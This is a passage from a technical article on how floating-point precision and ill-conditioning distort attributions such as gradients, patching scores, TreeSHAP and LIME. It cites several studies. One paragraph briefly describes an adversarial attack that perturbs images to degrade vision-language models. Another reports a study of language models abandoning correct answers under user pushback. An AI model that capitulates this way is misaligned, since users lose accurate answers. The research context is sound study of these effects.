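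A gradient whose cosine with the original is 0.9 has changed by at least 44% of its original length. If noise of 0.01% causes that change, it has been amplified more than 4,000 times. The bf16 forward pass shifts the hidden states (the layers' outputs) by 0.3 to 1.3% for a typical token, 30 to 130 times the noise that already spoils most of these gradients.

The cause is ill-conditioning rather than an unstable algorithm. Lee ran only the backward pass in fp32, using the hidden states from the bf16 run, and the result matched the ordinary bf16 gradient with a cosine of at least 0.996. The bf16 calculation therefore has a small backward error, since it gives nearly the right gradient for hidden states that are about 1% off. But the gradient changes so quickly from point to point that its value at those states is of little use for estimating its value at the original ones.

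Higham warns that a condition number depends on how one measures changes, and an earlier version of the noise test illustrates this. Lee had scaled the noise to the typical size of all the numbers in a token's hidden state instead of to each number separately, so small numbers moved by far more than their own rounding error. At σ = 10⁻⁷, which had no effect in the later version, one prompt's gradient almost exactly reversed direction (cosine −0.99).

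### Three layers and a dark patch

Lee then traced the fault in the 12B model by following the gradient backwards from the loss. On image prompts, the bf16 and fp32 gradients still agreed at layer 21, with a median cosine of 0.96, but the cosine fell to 0.6 at layer 19 and 0.2 at layer 17. To see which hidden states were responsible, Lee sent a fixed vector backwards from layer 21 to layer 11, using bf16 states in some layers and fp32 states in the rest. Agreement with the all-fp32 result was only 0.07 when the bf16 states were in layers 19 to 21, compared with 0.93 for layers 15 to 18 and 0.99 for layers 12 to 14.

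The sensitive parts are the MLPs, small networks within each layer that process every token separately. An MLP in this model multiplies a gate g by a second signal u, so its slope has two terms, g′u + gu′. Most of the sensitivity comes through the gate. With bf16 states in all layers, the agreement was 0.16. Blocking the gradient through the gates of layers 19 to 21 at image tokens raised it to 0.86, whereas blocking the gradient through u raised it only to 0.27.

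On the prompt with the largest gradient, one image token accounted for 54% of the squared length of the gradient arriving at layer 11. That token was a dark, low-contrast patch near the edge of the image, not the lesion. On two other prompts, the token with the largest share was a blank patch with more than 100 identical copies in the same image. Five prompts are too few to establish a pattern, as Lee points out, but a heat map of these gradients would have drawn attention to the background.

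The MLPs in layers 19 to 21 contribute little to the answer at image tokens. Setting their outputs to zero there raised the loss on 80 test answers only from 0.653 to 0.697, while doing so at text tokens raised it to 1.33. Other middle layers contributed just as little at image tokens, so layers 19 to 21 stand out only for how much gradient they pass back.

Even the fp32 gradient describes the loss only very close to the starting point, so exact arithmetic doesn't solve this problem. Lee moved the LoRA matrices of the lowest 12 layers a short distance against the gradient and divided the actual drop in the loss by the drop that the gradient predicted. For a step of length 10⁻⁵, the ratio was between 0.33 and 1.18. For a step ten times longer, it was 0.18 or less on three of the five prompts, and on one of those the loss rose. An analyst who switches to fp32 gets the right slope, but it holds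 over too short a distance to predict well what happens when a feature changes by a realistic amount.

### A steadier gradient that points elsewhere

Lee's repair blocks the gradient through the MLP outputs at image tokens in layers 19 to 21 and leaves the forward pass unchanged. Noise of 10⁻⁴ then hardly changes the gradient (cosines of at least 0.97). The median agreement between bf16 and fp32 rises from −0.02 to 0.43, which is still poor.

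The repair also improved training. Over four runs with different random starting values, the average loss on new scans was 0.296 with the repair and 0.336 without it, and the share of predicted lesion centres that fell inside the correct box rose from 75% to 88%. Every repaired run beat every unrepaired one. A single run entirely in fp32 reached a loss of 0.332, so the extra precision helped much less than the repair.

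However, the repaired gradient points in a different direction from the original fp32 gradient, with a cosine similarity between 0.01 and 0.35. Lee says explicitly that the experiment shows better training, not a better estimate of the true gradient. That may be enough for training, but an explanation has to describe the model, and the repaired gradient leaves out a route through which the image affects the output.

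The repaired gradient could still be a valid explanation. LRP and DeepLIFT also deliberately replace slopes with other quantities, and the small effect of zeroing the MLPs suggests that the missing route contributes little. A step of 10⁻⁴ along the repaired gradient lowered the loss on all five prompts, compared with four for the original gradient. A step three times as long lowered it on four prompts for the repaired gradient and three for the original. This is weak support, and it concerns changes to weights. To support the repaired gradient as an attribution, one would have to show that it predicts what happens when parts of the image or single activations change.

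### From training gradients to attributions

Lee's measurements concern the gradient of a loss, mostly with respect to added weights, and include no attribution scores. How far do they apply to attributions?

These results carry over almost directly to attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient with respect to hidden states, the same kind used in the layer-by-layer comparison, by the difference δ between two runs. With this loss as the output measure and these image prompts, bf16 scores for components below layer 17 of Gemma-4-12B would be based on gradients that bear little resemblance to the fp32 ones. Scores above layer 21 should be much more reliable. However, each score depends only on the gradient's component along δ, so a particular score could be more or less accurate than the cosine suggests.

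The error should also affect attribution scores for input features, though this is an inference. A gradient with respect to the input passes through every layer, including the three faulty ones, so gradient times input should inherit the error. The effect on integrated gradients is harder to predict. Averaging over many points would reduce errors that differ from point to point, but a few very large gradients could also dominate the average. Averaging over prompts didn't remove the error in Lee's gradients. After scaling ten image prompts' gradients to the same length and adding them, Lee found a cosine of only 0.08 between the bf16 and fp32 sums, because the gradients of different prompts were almost perpendicular and their errors grew as fast as their sum.

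Methods that don't use gradients, such as activation patching, Shapley values and direct logit attribution, avoid this fault. They use forward passes alone, where the bf16 hidden states were off by only about 1%. For Shapley values, Lin and colleagues' second theorem limits how far small changes in the output can move the scores. Gradients have no such guarantee, because two functions can be close everywhere and still have very different slopes.

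### When a test step is too small

An analyst could also avoid backpropagation by measuring a slope directly, changing the input by a small step and dividing the change in the output by the step size. This fails if the step is too small. Near 1, fp32 numbers are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. Suppose the function is f(x) = x, whose slope is 1, and the input starts at x = 1. A step of 10⁻⁸ is lost to rounding, so the measured slope is 0. A step of 7 × 10⁻⁸ rounds up to the next number, which gives a slope of 1.7. With a step of 10⁻³, the error is below 0.01%.

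A network has many more places where rounding can produce a jump. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied this in two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They moved the input vector x a distance ε in a direction v of length 1 and recorded the change in the vector f(x) that the model computes just before its logits:

D(ε, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

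As ε shrinks, D should approach ‖Jv‖, where J is the matrix of first derivatives. Islam and colleagues call this limit the absolute directional condition number. It describes one chosen direction, unlike an ordinary condition number, which describes the worst one. For the prompt "The capital of France is", its exact value ranged from 615 in the steepest direction to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ in the flattest.

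The measured values depended on the size of the step, and Islam and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- **Constant:** the step is so small that it rounds away, and the output doesn't change in a single bit. For this prompt in fp32, the limit was about 10⁻¹⁰ in every direction.
- **Chaotic:** the step survives, but rounding errors that grow from layer to layer determine the response. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, steep, flat and random directions all seemed about equally sensitive.
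- **Signal-dominated:** the real slope outweighs the rounding. At ε = 0.1, the steep directions gave larger responses than the flat ones, as they should.

In the chaotic regime, the output stays flat over long stretches and occasionally jumps. A jump of only 0.0001 over a step of 10⁻¹⁰ gives a slope of a million. In the tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the median slope between neighbouring points was 0 because of the flat stretches, while the mean was 3.8 million on one set of prompts and 8.8 million on another. These slopes reflect the spacing of fp32 numbers and the size of the step. Islam and colleagues say that the slopes are not claims about the ideal condition number, though the word "chaos" makes them sound like a property of the model.

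A step can also be too large, because then curvature distorts the slope. For a function of one variable, the error of a measured slope is at most about

½ |f″| h + 2u |f| / h

where h is the step and u the unit roundoff. The first term is the approximation error and the second is the rounding error. Together they are smallest at h = 2√(u|f|/|f″|). If f and f″ are both about 1, the best step is 0.0005 in fp32, with an error of 0.05%. In bf16 the best step is 0.125 and the error is 12.5%. A deep network rounds many times on the way to its output, so in practice the best step will often be larger and the accuracy worse.

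Islam and colleagues reduce the rounding error by repeating the measurement from starting points shifted by random amounts of about 10⁻⁹ and averaging the outputs before taking the difference. In the steepest direction, where the exact slope is 615, a single measurement gave over 900 and ten repetitions gave about 600. Increasing the repetitions from 100 to 4,000 changed the estimate little. Averaging works because the rounding errors differ from one starting point to the next while the slope stays the same. It can't help when the slope itself changes over a tiny distance, as in Gemma-4.

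The three regimes moved to larger steps in bf16 and to smaller steps in 64-bit arithmetic. The same rounding problem affects any stability score that divides by the size of a perturbation, including Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's L̂. If such a score keeps rising as the perturbation shrinks towards the rounding level, it is probably measuring rounding error.

Rounding can also change the predicted word, but mainly when the top two words' logits are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues constructed an input with such a near-tie and mapped the predicted word on a grid with a spacing of 10⁻¹⁰. About 16% of neighbouring points had different predicted words. When the predicted word changes, an attribution of "the logit of the predicted word" switches to a different output.

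### Small differences between large outputs

Patching scores are differences between outputs, so they are exposed to cancellation even when no gradient is involved. Pythia-70M, a small research language model, is a severe example. Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026), in *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*, found that its logits have a median of 1,061, while the top two typically differ by 0.73. Between 1,024 and 2,048, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 8 apart. In bf16, the model's top candidates therefore often round to the same logit, and its average loss rises from 4.55 to 6.68, so the probability it gives to the correct next token falls by a factor of about eight.

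Suppose the right word has a logit of 1,061.4 and the wrong one 1,060.6. Both round to 1,064, so the measured difference is 0 instead of 0.8. If patching a component lowers the right word's logit by 1, to 1,060.4, the logit still rounds to 1,064 and the component seems to have no effect. If patching lowers the logit by 2, the logit rounds to 1,056 and the effect seems to be 8. fp32 would keep the difference, as with 1000.3 − 999.8.

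The large offset is shared by all logits, so it doesn't change the softmax. With the weights still in bf16 but the arithmetic in fp32, the loss was 4.56, which shows that the information was lost in the calculation and not in the weights. Patching scores should therefore benefit from the method that direct logit attribution uses, which is to subtract the two words' output weights in fp32 first and then multiply the final vector by the result. This removes the shared offset before it can obscure the difference between the two logits.

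Most models are less extreme. Running the image classifier DeiT-Tiny in bf16 changed its accuracy by at most 0.46 percentage points. Salishev and colleagues also used DeiT-Tiny to compare cancellation factors directly with rounding errors, which is rarely done. They rewrote its multiplications as differences of squares, which creates large terms that nearly cancel. They then measured the bf16 error of the attention output against 64-bit arithmetic.

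| Cancellation factor | Factor × bf16 unit roundoff | Error, rounding the sums before subtracting | Error, subtracting term by term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 25% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| 543 | 212% | 57.4% | 14.4% |

The factor correctly indicates which calculation is worse, but it overstates the errors. The order of the operations also matters a lot. Rescaling the two factors of each product to similar sizes cut the errors further, to 1.0% and 2.7%. Both cases fit the theory, but two are too few to establish a rule.

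Large internal values are not harmful in themselves. Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026), in *Induced Numerical Instability*, prove that if a function's output changes by at most L times the change in its input, rounding the input and the output causes an error of at most about

u · (L‖x‖ + ‖f(x)‖)

The absolute error grows with the size of the values, but the relative error needn't, because floating-point steps grow in proportion. Relative error becomes a problem when a later step subtracts most of the value away, as with Pythia's logits, or when a whole set of numbers has to share one fixed step size. For instance, an 8-bit integer format with a largest value of 127 has steps of 1, so anything smaller than 0.5 becomes 0.

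Wong and colleagues used their bound to design an attack. They altered images slightly so that the numbers inside three vision-language models grew, and the quality of the models' answers dropped. The attack also favours images to which the model is sensitive even in exact arithmetic, so the drop doesn't measure rounding alone.

### When precision changes what there is to explain

A rounding error can change one word of generated text and, as a result, everything after it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked language models factual questions, objected to the answers, and had another model label whether each model stuck to a correct answer. The models always chose the most likely word, with no random sampling. For one model, the labels from bf16 agreed with those from fp32 in 88.4% of cases. Agreement with fp32 was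 only slightly higher for fp16, at 89.6%, although its steps are eight times finer than bf16's.

So about one label in ten changed. Some of these changes may come from the grader, which agreed with a human on 81% of a sample and could judge two wordings of the same answer differently. The labels describe behaviour, not attributions, but Aamir and Bin Adil used such labels to look for a direction inside each model. They subtracted the average activation when the model held firm from the average when it gave in. Removing that direction from Qwen2.5-7B lowered the rate of giving in by 4.8 percentage points. Label changes could hide an effect of that size, although changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out in the rate. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore ran everything in fp32, where directions fitted on a CPU and a GPU had a cosine similarity of 1.0000.

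The software can affect a model's behavior even at full precision. Intervening on activations requires a special implementation of the model. In fp32, that implementation of Llama-3.1-8B got stuck in repetitive text in 13% of conversations, compared with under 1% for ordinary software with the same weights. Aamir and Bin Adil don't trace this difference to rounding. Whatever the cause, a researcher who explains the special implementation is explaining a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

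Quantisation stores a model's weights in 8 or 4 bits to save memory. This changes the model itself, so if the original and quantised versions have different attributions, both may be right.

### Circuits found in 8 bits

Activation patching can work at surprisingly low precision if the right numbers stay at higher precision. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) tested this with ACDC, a program that finds circuits by patching a model's connections one at a time and deleting those whose effect is below a threshold. ACDC takes about 100 minutes on GPT-2 Small, so a faster version would be useful.

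Converting the whole model to an 8-bit floating-point format ruined the results. The format has only four significant bits, so it has no values between 16 and 18, and 16 + 0.9 rounds to 16. When a patched head changes its output slightly, the change can be lost when the model adds it to the much larger running vector. A small effect on the output can also round to zero, and ACDC then deletes a connection it should have kept.

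PAHQ keeps the head under test in fp32, runs the other heads in 8 bits and the rest of the model in bf16, and converts the heads' results to fp32 before combining them. The table compares the circuits with ones researchers worked out by hand. The score is roughly the probability that a method ranks a connection from the known circuit above one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Edge attribution patching applies the gradient-based estimate to connections.

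| Task | ACDC, full precision | ACDC, all 8-bit | ACDC with PAHQ | Edge attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the right person | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Comparing numbers | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Completing code documentation | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

PAHQ cut the running time on GPT-2 Small from 99 to 21 minutes and the memory by about a third. On the name task, it lost far less accuracy through rounding than attribution patching lost through its straight-line approximation. But with a different measure of the output, attribution patching scored higher on the number task, at 0.89 to PAHQ's 0.84. In a separate test on the name task, reducing the other heads from 16 bits to 8 lowered the score only from 0.96 to 0.93, but reducing them to 4 bits lowered it to 0.61.

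Wang and colleagues argue that the score depends mainly on the precision of the component under test, though they acknowledge that their support for this is mostly empirical. Another reason may be that a patching score compares two runs, so errors in the parts of the network that the patch doesn't affect are the same in both and cancel. A gradient has no second run to subtract, and Lee found that small errors in the forward pass could reverse it. The two results are therefore compatible, especially since the name task uses prompts of about 20 words and Lee's worst cases had thousands of tokens.

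### Depth, length and parameter count

Every layer of a network adds its own rounding errors, so deeper networks might need more precision. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (Tarawneh, 2026) works out when they do. The experiments add random noise of relative size η to every weight matrix and every activation that enters a multiplication. The "precision floor" is the noise level at which a network's accuracy falls halfway to chance.

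Suppose that each of D layers adds an independent error of relative size cη to the output. Independent errors add up in squares, so the total is cη√D and the amplification, G, is c√D. The floor is the noise level at which the amplified noise becomes too large:

η_floor = Λ / G

Tarawneh found that Λ was about 1.45, give or take 14%, across 13 trained architectures. The floor of a plain network should therefore fall with the square root of its depth D, and in small plain networks it fell somewhat faster. Modern networks usually add each layer's output to a running vector, and if they also scale each layer's contribution by 1/√D, the sum of the squares no longer grows with D. In tests, that scaling removed the penalty for depth, and in one image transformer that used it, going from 2 to 32 layers reduced the precision needed from 3.0 to 2.3 bits.

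Tarawneh also tested nine public language models. The table shows the noise level that halved each model's accuracy at predicting the next word. Width is the number of entries in the running vector.

| Model | Layers | Width | Noise that halves accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 768 | 14.6% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 20.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 1,280 | 26.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 30.1% |
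| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 5.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 8.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 12.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 21.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 20.2% |

The 48-layer GPT-2 model tolerates twice as much noise as the 12-layer one, but it is also wider and has more parameters, so depth may not be the reason. The Pythia models partly separate these factors. Pythia-1.4B has the same number of layers as Pythia-410M but is twice as wide, and it tolerates 60% more noise. It has the same width as Pythia-1B but more layers, and it tolerates slightly less noise. Width therefore seems to help and depth may hurt a little, but each comparison rests on one pair of models. Model family also matters, since GPT-2 Medium has the same number of layers and the same width as Pythia-410M but tolerates 63% more noise.

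All of this concerns accuracy, but a model can pass every accuracy test in bf16 and still give unusable gradients. Halving GPT-2's accuracy took noise of 15 to 30%, whereas noise of 0.01% spoiled most of the lower-layer gradients on image prompts in Gemma-4-12B. The models and the kinds of noise differ, so the exact ratio means little, but those differences probably don't account for a gap of three orders of magnitude.

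Depth can also mean how far down in a model a component sits. In Gemma-4, lower components had worse gradients. On text prompts, the agreement declined steadily on the way down, as it would if errors accumulated layer by layer. On image prompts, however, most of the decline happened within a few layers, so a component's position relative to those layers mattered more than the number of layers above it.

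The evidence on context length is more direct because Lee lengthened the same kind of prompt. In the 12B model, agreement worsened as Lee added more unrelated text to a text prompt. Padding prompts for the 31B model with one sentence repeated 140 times gave cosines of −0.13 to 0.07, so length seems to be enough even without varied content. The cause is unknown. The long text prompts were less sensitive to artificial noise than the image prompts, with cosines of 0.91 to 0.99 at σ = 10⁻⁴, and Lee didn't test the repair on them. These experiments also don't show that length has the same effect outside the Gemma-4 family.

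The effect shows no clear trend with parameter count. Gemma-4-31B was about as badly affected as the 12B model, while Qwen3.8-27B, which lies between them in size and has more layers than either, was mostly unaffected. Lee can't explain why. Lee stored the weights of every model except the 12B one in 4 bits, so differences between models may partly reflect quantization, although each model had the same weights in its bf16 and fp32 runs.

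Circuit discovery doesn't settle the question either. Wang and colleagues ran PAHQ on GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL. Its circuits reproduced the models' outputs about equally well at all three sizes, and much better than circuits from edge attribution patching did. But full-precision ACDC took too much compute to run on these models, so nobody knows how much the low precision degraded the circuits. The evidence that 8 bits are nearly enough for patching comes from GPT-2 Small and two smaller models.

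## What does a condition number reveal when explanations come from solving equations?

Some attribution methods solve a system of linear equations to compute their scores. Errors in such systems are easier to bound than rounding errors in a deep network, because a single number, the condition number of the matrix, limits how much they can grow.

### The condition number of a matrix

Write the system as Ax = b, where A is a matrix of known numbers, b a list of known values and x the list of unknowns. A matrix stretches some vectors more than others, and its condition number is the largest stretch divided by the smallest:

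κ(A) = ‖A‖ · ‖A⁻¹‖

If b changes by Δb, the solution changes by Δx = A⁻¹Δb, whose length is at most ‖A⁻¹‖ · ‖Δb‖. And since b = Ax, the length of b is at most ‖A‖ · ‖x‖. Together these give

‖Δx‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ κ(A) · ‖Δb‖ / ‖b‖

Small errors in A have about the same effect as errors in b. Roughly, a condition number of 10⁵ can cost five decimal digits.

Take these two equations:

1.01x₁ + 0.99x₂ = 2
0.99x₁ + 1.01x₂ = 2

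The solution is (1, 1). The matrix doubles the length of (1, 1) but shrinks (1, −1) to a fiftieth of its length, so κ = 2/0.02 = 100. Changing the right-hand sides by 1%, to 2.02 and 1.98, moves the solution to (2, 0), a 100% change. Changing them by 10%, to 2.2 and 1.8, moves it to (11, −9).

The two columns of the matrix are almost identical, so the equations fix the sum of x₁ and x₂ but barely constrain their difference. With decision trees, an algorithm can create near-duplicate columns unnecessarily, while in regression they can come from the data.

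### Shapley values for decision trees

A decision tree sends an input left or right at a series of splits until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. TreeSHAP, the usual way to explain such models, computes exact Shapley values without trying every subset of features. If a subset omits a feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches at that feature's splits and weights them by their shares of the training data.

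Suppose the path to one leaf tests three features, and each split sends half of the training data each way. The leaf's value is 24, every other leaf's value is 0, and the input passes all three tests. With no features known, the prediction is 24/8 = 3, and learning each feature doubles it. The three features play identical roles, so each gets a score of (24 − 3)/3 = 7.

In general, let γⱼ be the factor by which knowing feature j multiplies the leaf's contribution. It is 2 here, and would be 0 if the input failed the test. To score one feature, a program multiplies the other features' factors within each subset and adds up the products separately for each subset size. These sums are the coefficients of a polynomial:

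(1 + γ₁y)(1 + γ₂y) … = c₀ + c₁y + c₂y² + …

For two other features that both have γ = 2, the polynomial is 1 + 4y + 4y². The Shapley weights for subsets of size 0, 1 and 2 are ⅓, ⅙ and ⅓, so the weighted sum of the coefficients is ⅓ + 4/6 + 4/3 = 7/3. Multiplying by the starting prediction of 3 gives the score of 7.

Linear TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm from 2022, stores each polynomial as a list of its values at fixed points, because multiplying two such lists takes less time than multiplying two polynomials. At y = −1, 0 and 1, the polynomial in the example has the values 1, 1 and 9. To recover the coefficients, the algorithm has to solve

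c₀ − c₁ + c₂ = 1
c₀ = 1
c₀ + c₁ + c₂ = 9

A matrix whose columns hold successive powers of a list of points is a Vandermonde matrix. This one has a condition number of only 3.2, but a deeper tree needs higher powers, whose columns are increasingly similar. For example, the columns for y¹⁸ and y²⁰ both equal 1 at y = ±1, and both are below 0.00001 at y = 0.5. With real-valued points, the condition number grows exponentially with tree depth. Li, Yu and Low (2026) found in *TreeGrad-Ranker* that it exceeds 100,000 at depth 20.

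Losing five digits would be tolerable by itself, since 64-bit arithmetic has about 16. However, *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) reports that the condition number is typically above 10¹² by a degree of about 40. That leaves about four digits.

To measure the actual errors, Li and colleagues trained trees of increasing depth on a dataset with 11 features, few enough to compute the true Shapley values from all 2,048 subsets. The error of Linear TreeSHAP was up to 10¹⁵ times that of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap. The ratio is large partly because TreeGrad-Shap is very accurate. If its error is near the 64-bit limit of about 10⁻¹⁶, the worst error of Linear TreeSHAP would be around 0.1, which is still enough to make the scores useless for a model that outputs a probability.

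### When ordinary TreeSHAP fails

Ordinary TreeSHAP has a similar problem, even though it doesn't use a Vandermonde matrix. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) trained tree ensembles of increasing maximum depth on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing, and checked completeness at each depth. TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32.

They attribute this to cancellation. TreeSHAP uses coefficients that can be as large as binomial coefficients (up to about 6 × 10⁸ for a depth of 32), then adds them with alternating signs. The completeness test may understate the error, because errors of +5 in one feature and −5 in another leave the total unchanged.

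An earlier study, *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), found numerical errors that grew exponentially with tree depth. It used an artificial tree in which only the feature at the root affects the prediction, so every other feature should have a Shapley value of exactly 0. At a depth of about 50, the errors swamped the Shapley values.

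Karczmarz and colleagues also found a discrepancy on real data. For a model trained on NHANES, an American health survey with 79 columns in their version, different implementations of the same Shapley values ranked the top ten features differently, although the scores differed by less than 1% on average. They suspect numerical differences between the implementations. But rounding errors could grow very little, because the arithmetic was 64-bit and the trees had a depth of only 4, so each path involved at most four factors. The programs may have differed in some detail other than rounding, and features with nearly equal scores can swap places after any tiny change.

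Many practical models are probably safe. Wettenstein and colleagues' small benchmark models have a depth of 6, while the single trees that Li and colleagues explain have depths from 10 to 50.

### The same values without the bad equations

Both 2026 algorithms start from a different formula for the same Shapley value. Let every other feature be present independently with probability p, work out the average effect of adding feature i, and then average over all values of p from 0 to 1. For one leaf, this gives

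φᵢ = c · (γᵢ − 1) · ∫₀¹ Π (1 − p + pγⱼ) dp

where c is the leaf's contribution with no features known and the product runs over the other features on the path. In the example, the integral of (1 + p)² is 7/3, and 3 × (2 − 1) × 7/3 = 7, as before.

No factor in the product is negative, so nothing cancels inside the integral. The programs calculate the integral by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which takes a positively weighted sum of the function's values at a few points. The result is exact for a polynomial if there are enough points, and in the example two are enough (p = 0.211 and 0.789, each with weight ½).

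Li and colleagues set the number of points to about half the tree's depth, which makes the integral exact apart from rounding. Wettenstein and colleagues always use eight points. In their deepest benchmark model, a path can involve 48 different features, so an exact answer could require 24 points. Eight points leave a small approximation error, but in their tests it was below the rounding error of the fp32 output, and even six gave acceptable accuracy. Their program was 1.06 to 10.59 times faster than TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, and they have merged it into XGBoost, a popular library for tree models.

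So the algorithm was at fault, and the Shapley value wasn't. Linear TreeSHAP took a detour through the polynomial's coefficients, which are hard to recover from its values, although the final score doesn't require them. (A feature's contributions from different leaves can still have opposite signs and nearly cancel. That would be a property of the tree.)

Another option is to compute Banzhaf values instead. They give every subset of features the same weight, which amounts to fixing p at ½, so each leaf needs only one number rather than a polynomial. Karczmarz and colleagues found that Banzhaf values had negligible errors on the artificial tree and gave similar feature rankings on real data, especially for boosted trees. But Banzhaf values aren't complete, so a reader can't interpret them as shares of the prediction.

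### A perfect condition number isn't enough

Li and colleagues also tried to repair Linear TreeSHAP by spacing the points evenly around the unit circle in the complex plane, which gives the Vandermonde matrix a condition number of exactly 1 for any number of points. Yet the error of this version, TreeProb, was already 10⁻⁸ with 35 points and rose to 10 with 65.

Mohammadi and colleagues encountered the same problem with product-kernel models. These models compare an input with every training example by multiplying one similarity factor per feature, so their Shapley values involve the same kind of polynomial, with a degree one less than the number of features. The table shows the gap between the known total and the sum of the scores from each of three algorithms, averaged over five inputs. The first algorithm computes the polynomial's coefficients by adding and multiplying. The other two recover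 them from the polynomial's values, one using points on the unit circle and the other using real points.

| Features | Adding and multiplying | Unit circle (κ = 1) | Real-valued points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 25 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.23 |
| 50 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.01 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10²² |

A perfectly conditioned system can give an error of 50 million because the bound limits the error relative to the length of the whole solution, which the largest coefficients dominate. With 100 features whose similarity factors are all close to 1, the coefficients range from 1 to about 5 × 10²⁸. A rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ relative to the largest coefficient is about 5 × 10¹², which is far larger than the smallest coefficients. The Shapley weights are smallest where the coefficients are largest, so the small coefficients affect the score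 as much as the large ones, and their errors make it badly wrong. Mohammadi and colleagues also attribute the error to the enormous range of the numbers and the cancellation that follows.

Even a step with a small condition number can lead to large errors if an algorithm repeats it many times. In an early version of Linear TreeSHAP, the condition number of the central step stays below 100 even at depth 100, but the error still blows up. Li and colleagues suspect that the cause is how often the algorithm repeats the step. A step that can double an error, repeated 50 times, can multiply it by about 10¹⁵.

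### Nearly identical features in LIME

LIME and KernelSHAP solve equations for a different reason. KernelSHAP, like LIME, gets its scores by fitting a linear model to the outputs of many queries, and both do this by least squares. If X has a row for each query and a column for each feature, and y lists the outputs, the coefficients β solve

XᵀXβ = Xᵀy

with an extra weight on each query that the formula leaves out.

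The two equations at the start of this section can serve as a small LIME fit in which each row is a query. In both queries, the two features have nearly the same value. If the model outputs 2 and 2, each feature gets a coefficient of 1. If it outputs 2.2 and 1.8, the coefficients are 11 and −9. Both fits are exact, so computing with more digits would give the same coefficients. Unlike with the trees, a better algorithm would not help, because these queries contain almost no information about how to divide the effect between the two features.

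The usual response is regularisation, which adds a penalty λ‖β‖² on large coefficients and so replaces XᵀX with XᵀX + λI. With λ = 0.1, the condition number of this matrix falls from 10,000 to 41. Outputs of 2 and 2 now give the coefficients (0.976, 0.976), and outputs of 2.02 and 1.98 give (0.980, 0.972) instead of (2, 0). But a model that computes 2x₁ would output exactly 2.02 and 1.98. Although this model ignores x₂ completely, regularisation gives it almost the same explanation as a model that uses both features equally. Regularisation hides the sensitivity by biasing the coefficients, and a stability test on the regularised scores wouldn't detect this.

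Someone explaining a model, rather than a fixed dataset, can choose queries that improve the conditioning. Setting x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0, then doing the reverse, makes X perfectly conditioned. LIME's standard procedure for tables varies numerical features separately, so correlations between them needn't make X ill-conditioned. But this means querying the model on unrealistic inputs, such as a 30-year-old with 40 years of work experience, where its behaviour may be irrelevant or strange. Requiring realistic queries brings the conditioning problem back.

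### KernelSHAP is different

KernelSHAP's matrix records only which features are present in each query, as ones and zeros, so correlations between the features' values don't affect it. If a program uses every subset with its proper weight, the features are interchangeable in the matrix, and it stretches every vector whose entries sum to zero by the same factor. Completeness fixes the remaining direction, so the problem left to solve has a condition number of exactly 1, for any model and any number of features.

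Sampling breaks this symmetry. To divide credit between two features, KernelSHAP needs subsets that contain one but not the other. With 20 features, only about 28% of its random subsets separate a given pair this way. A small sample may include few or no such subsets for some pairs, but drawing more subsets fixes this.

Correlation between features can still affect KernelSHAP scores through the values used to replace missing features. For example, a model that computes 11x₁ − 9x₂, where the two features are nearly always equal, outputs 2 at (1, 1). Replacing missing features with zeros gives scores of 11 and −9, which match the formula's coefficients. Replacing them with values that are plausible given the known feature yields an output of about 2 whichever feature is known, so both features score about 1. Both sets of scores come from well-conditioned equations. They differ because the two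 replacement methods define the effect of a missing feature differently.

### How sensitive is each score?

The condition number of a whole matrix doesn't show which scores are at risk. If a third feature is unrelated to the two near-duplicates, its coefficient is safe even though the matrix is ill-conditioned. *Not Every Term Adds New Structure* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact result for each score separately. The paper is about symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits some data, but the theorem applies to any least-squares fit.

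Scale each feature's column to length 1 and call it uᵢ. Fit a target v by least squares, with coefficients αᵢ, so that feature i contributes qᵢ = αᵢuᵢ. Now fit uᵢ itself as well as possible using the other columns. Let rᵢ be the part left over and νᵢ its length, which is 1 if the feature is unrelated to the others and near 0 if they can almost reproduce it. If no column is an exact combination of the others, then

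largest possible ‖Δqᵢ‖ / ‖Δv‖ = 1/νᵢ

Feature i's coefficient depends only on the part of v that lies along rᵢ, and its least-squares value is αᵢ = (rᵢ · v)/νᵢ². If v changes by Δv, the coefficient changes by (rᵢ · Δv)/νᵢ². Since rᵢ has length νᵢ, the size of this change is at most ‖Δv‖/νᵢ, and it equals that bound when Δv is parallel to rᵢ.

For the two near-duplicates, ν is 0.02, so the sensitivity is 50. An unrelated third feature would have a sensitivity of 1. The sensitivity 1/νᵢ is the square root of feature i's diagonal entry in G⁻¹, where G is the matrix of dot products between the scaled columns, so inverting one matrix gives the sensitivity of every score. Statisticians call the squared sensitivity the variance inflation factor when the columns have a mean of zero.

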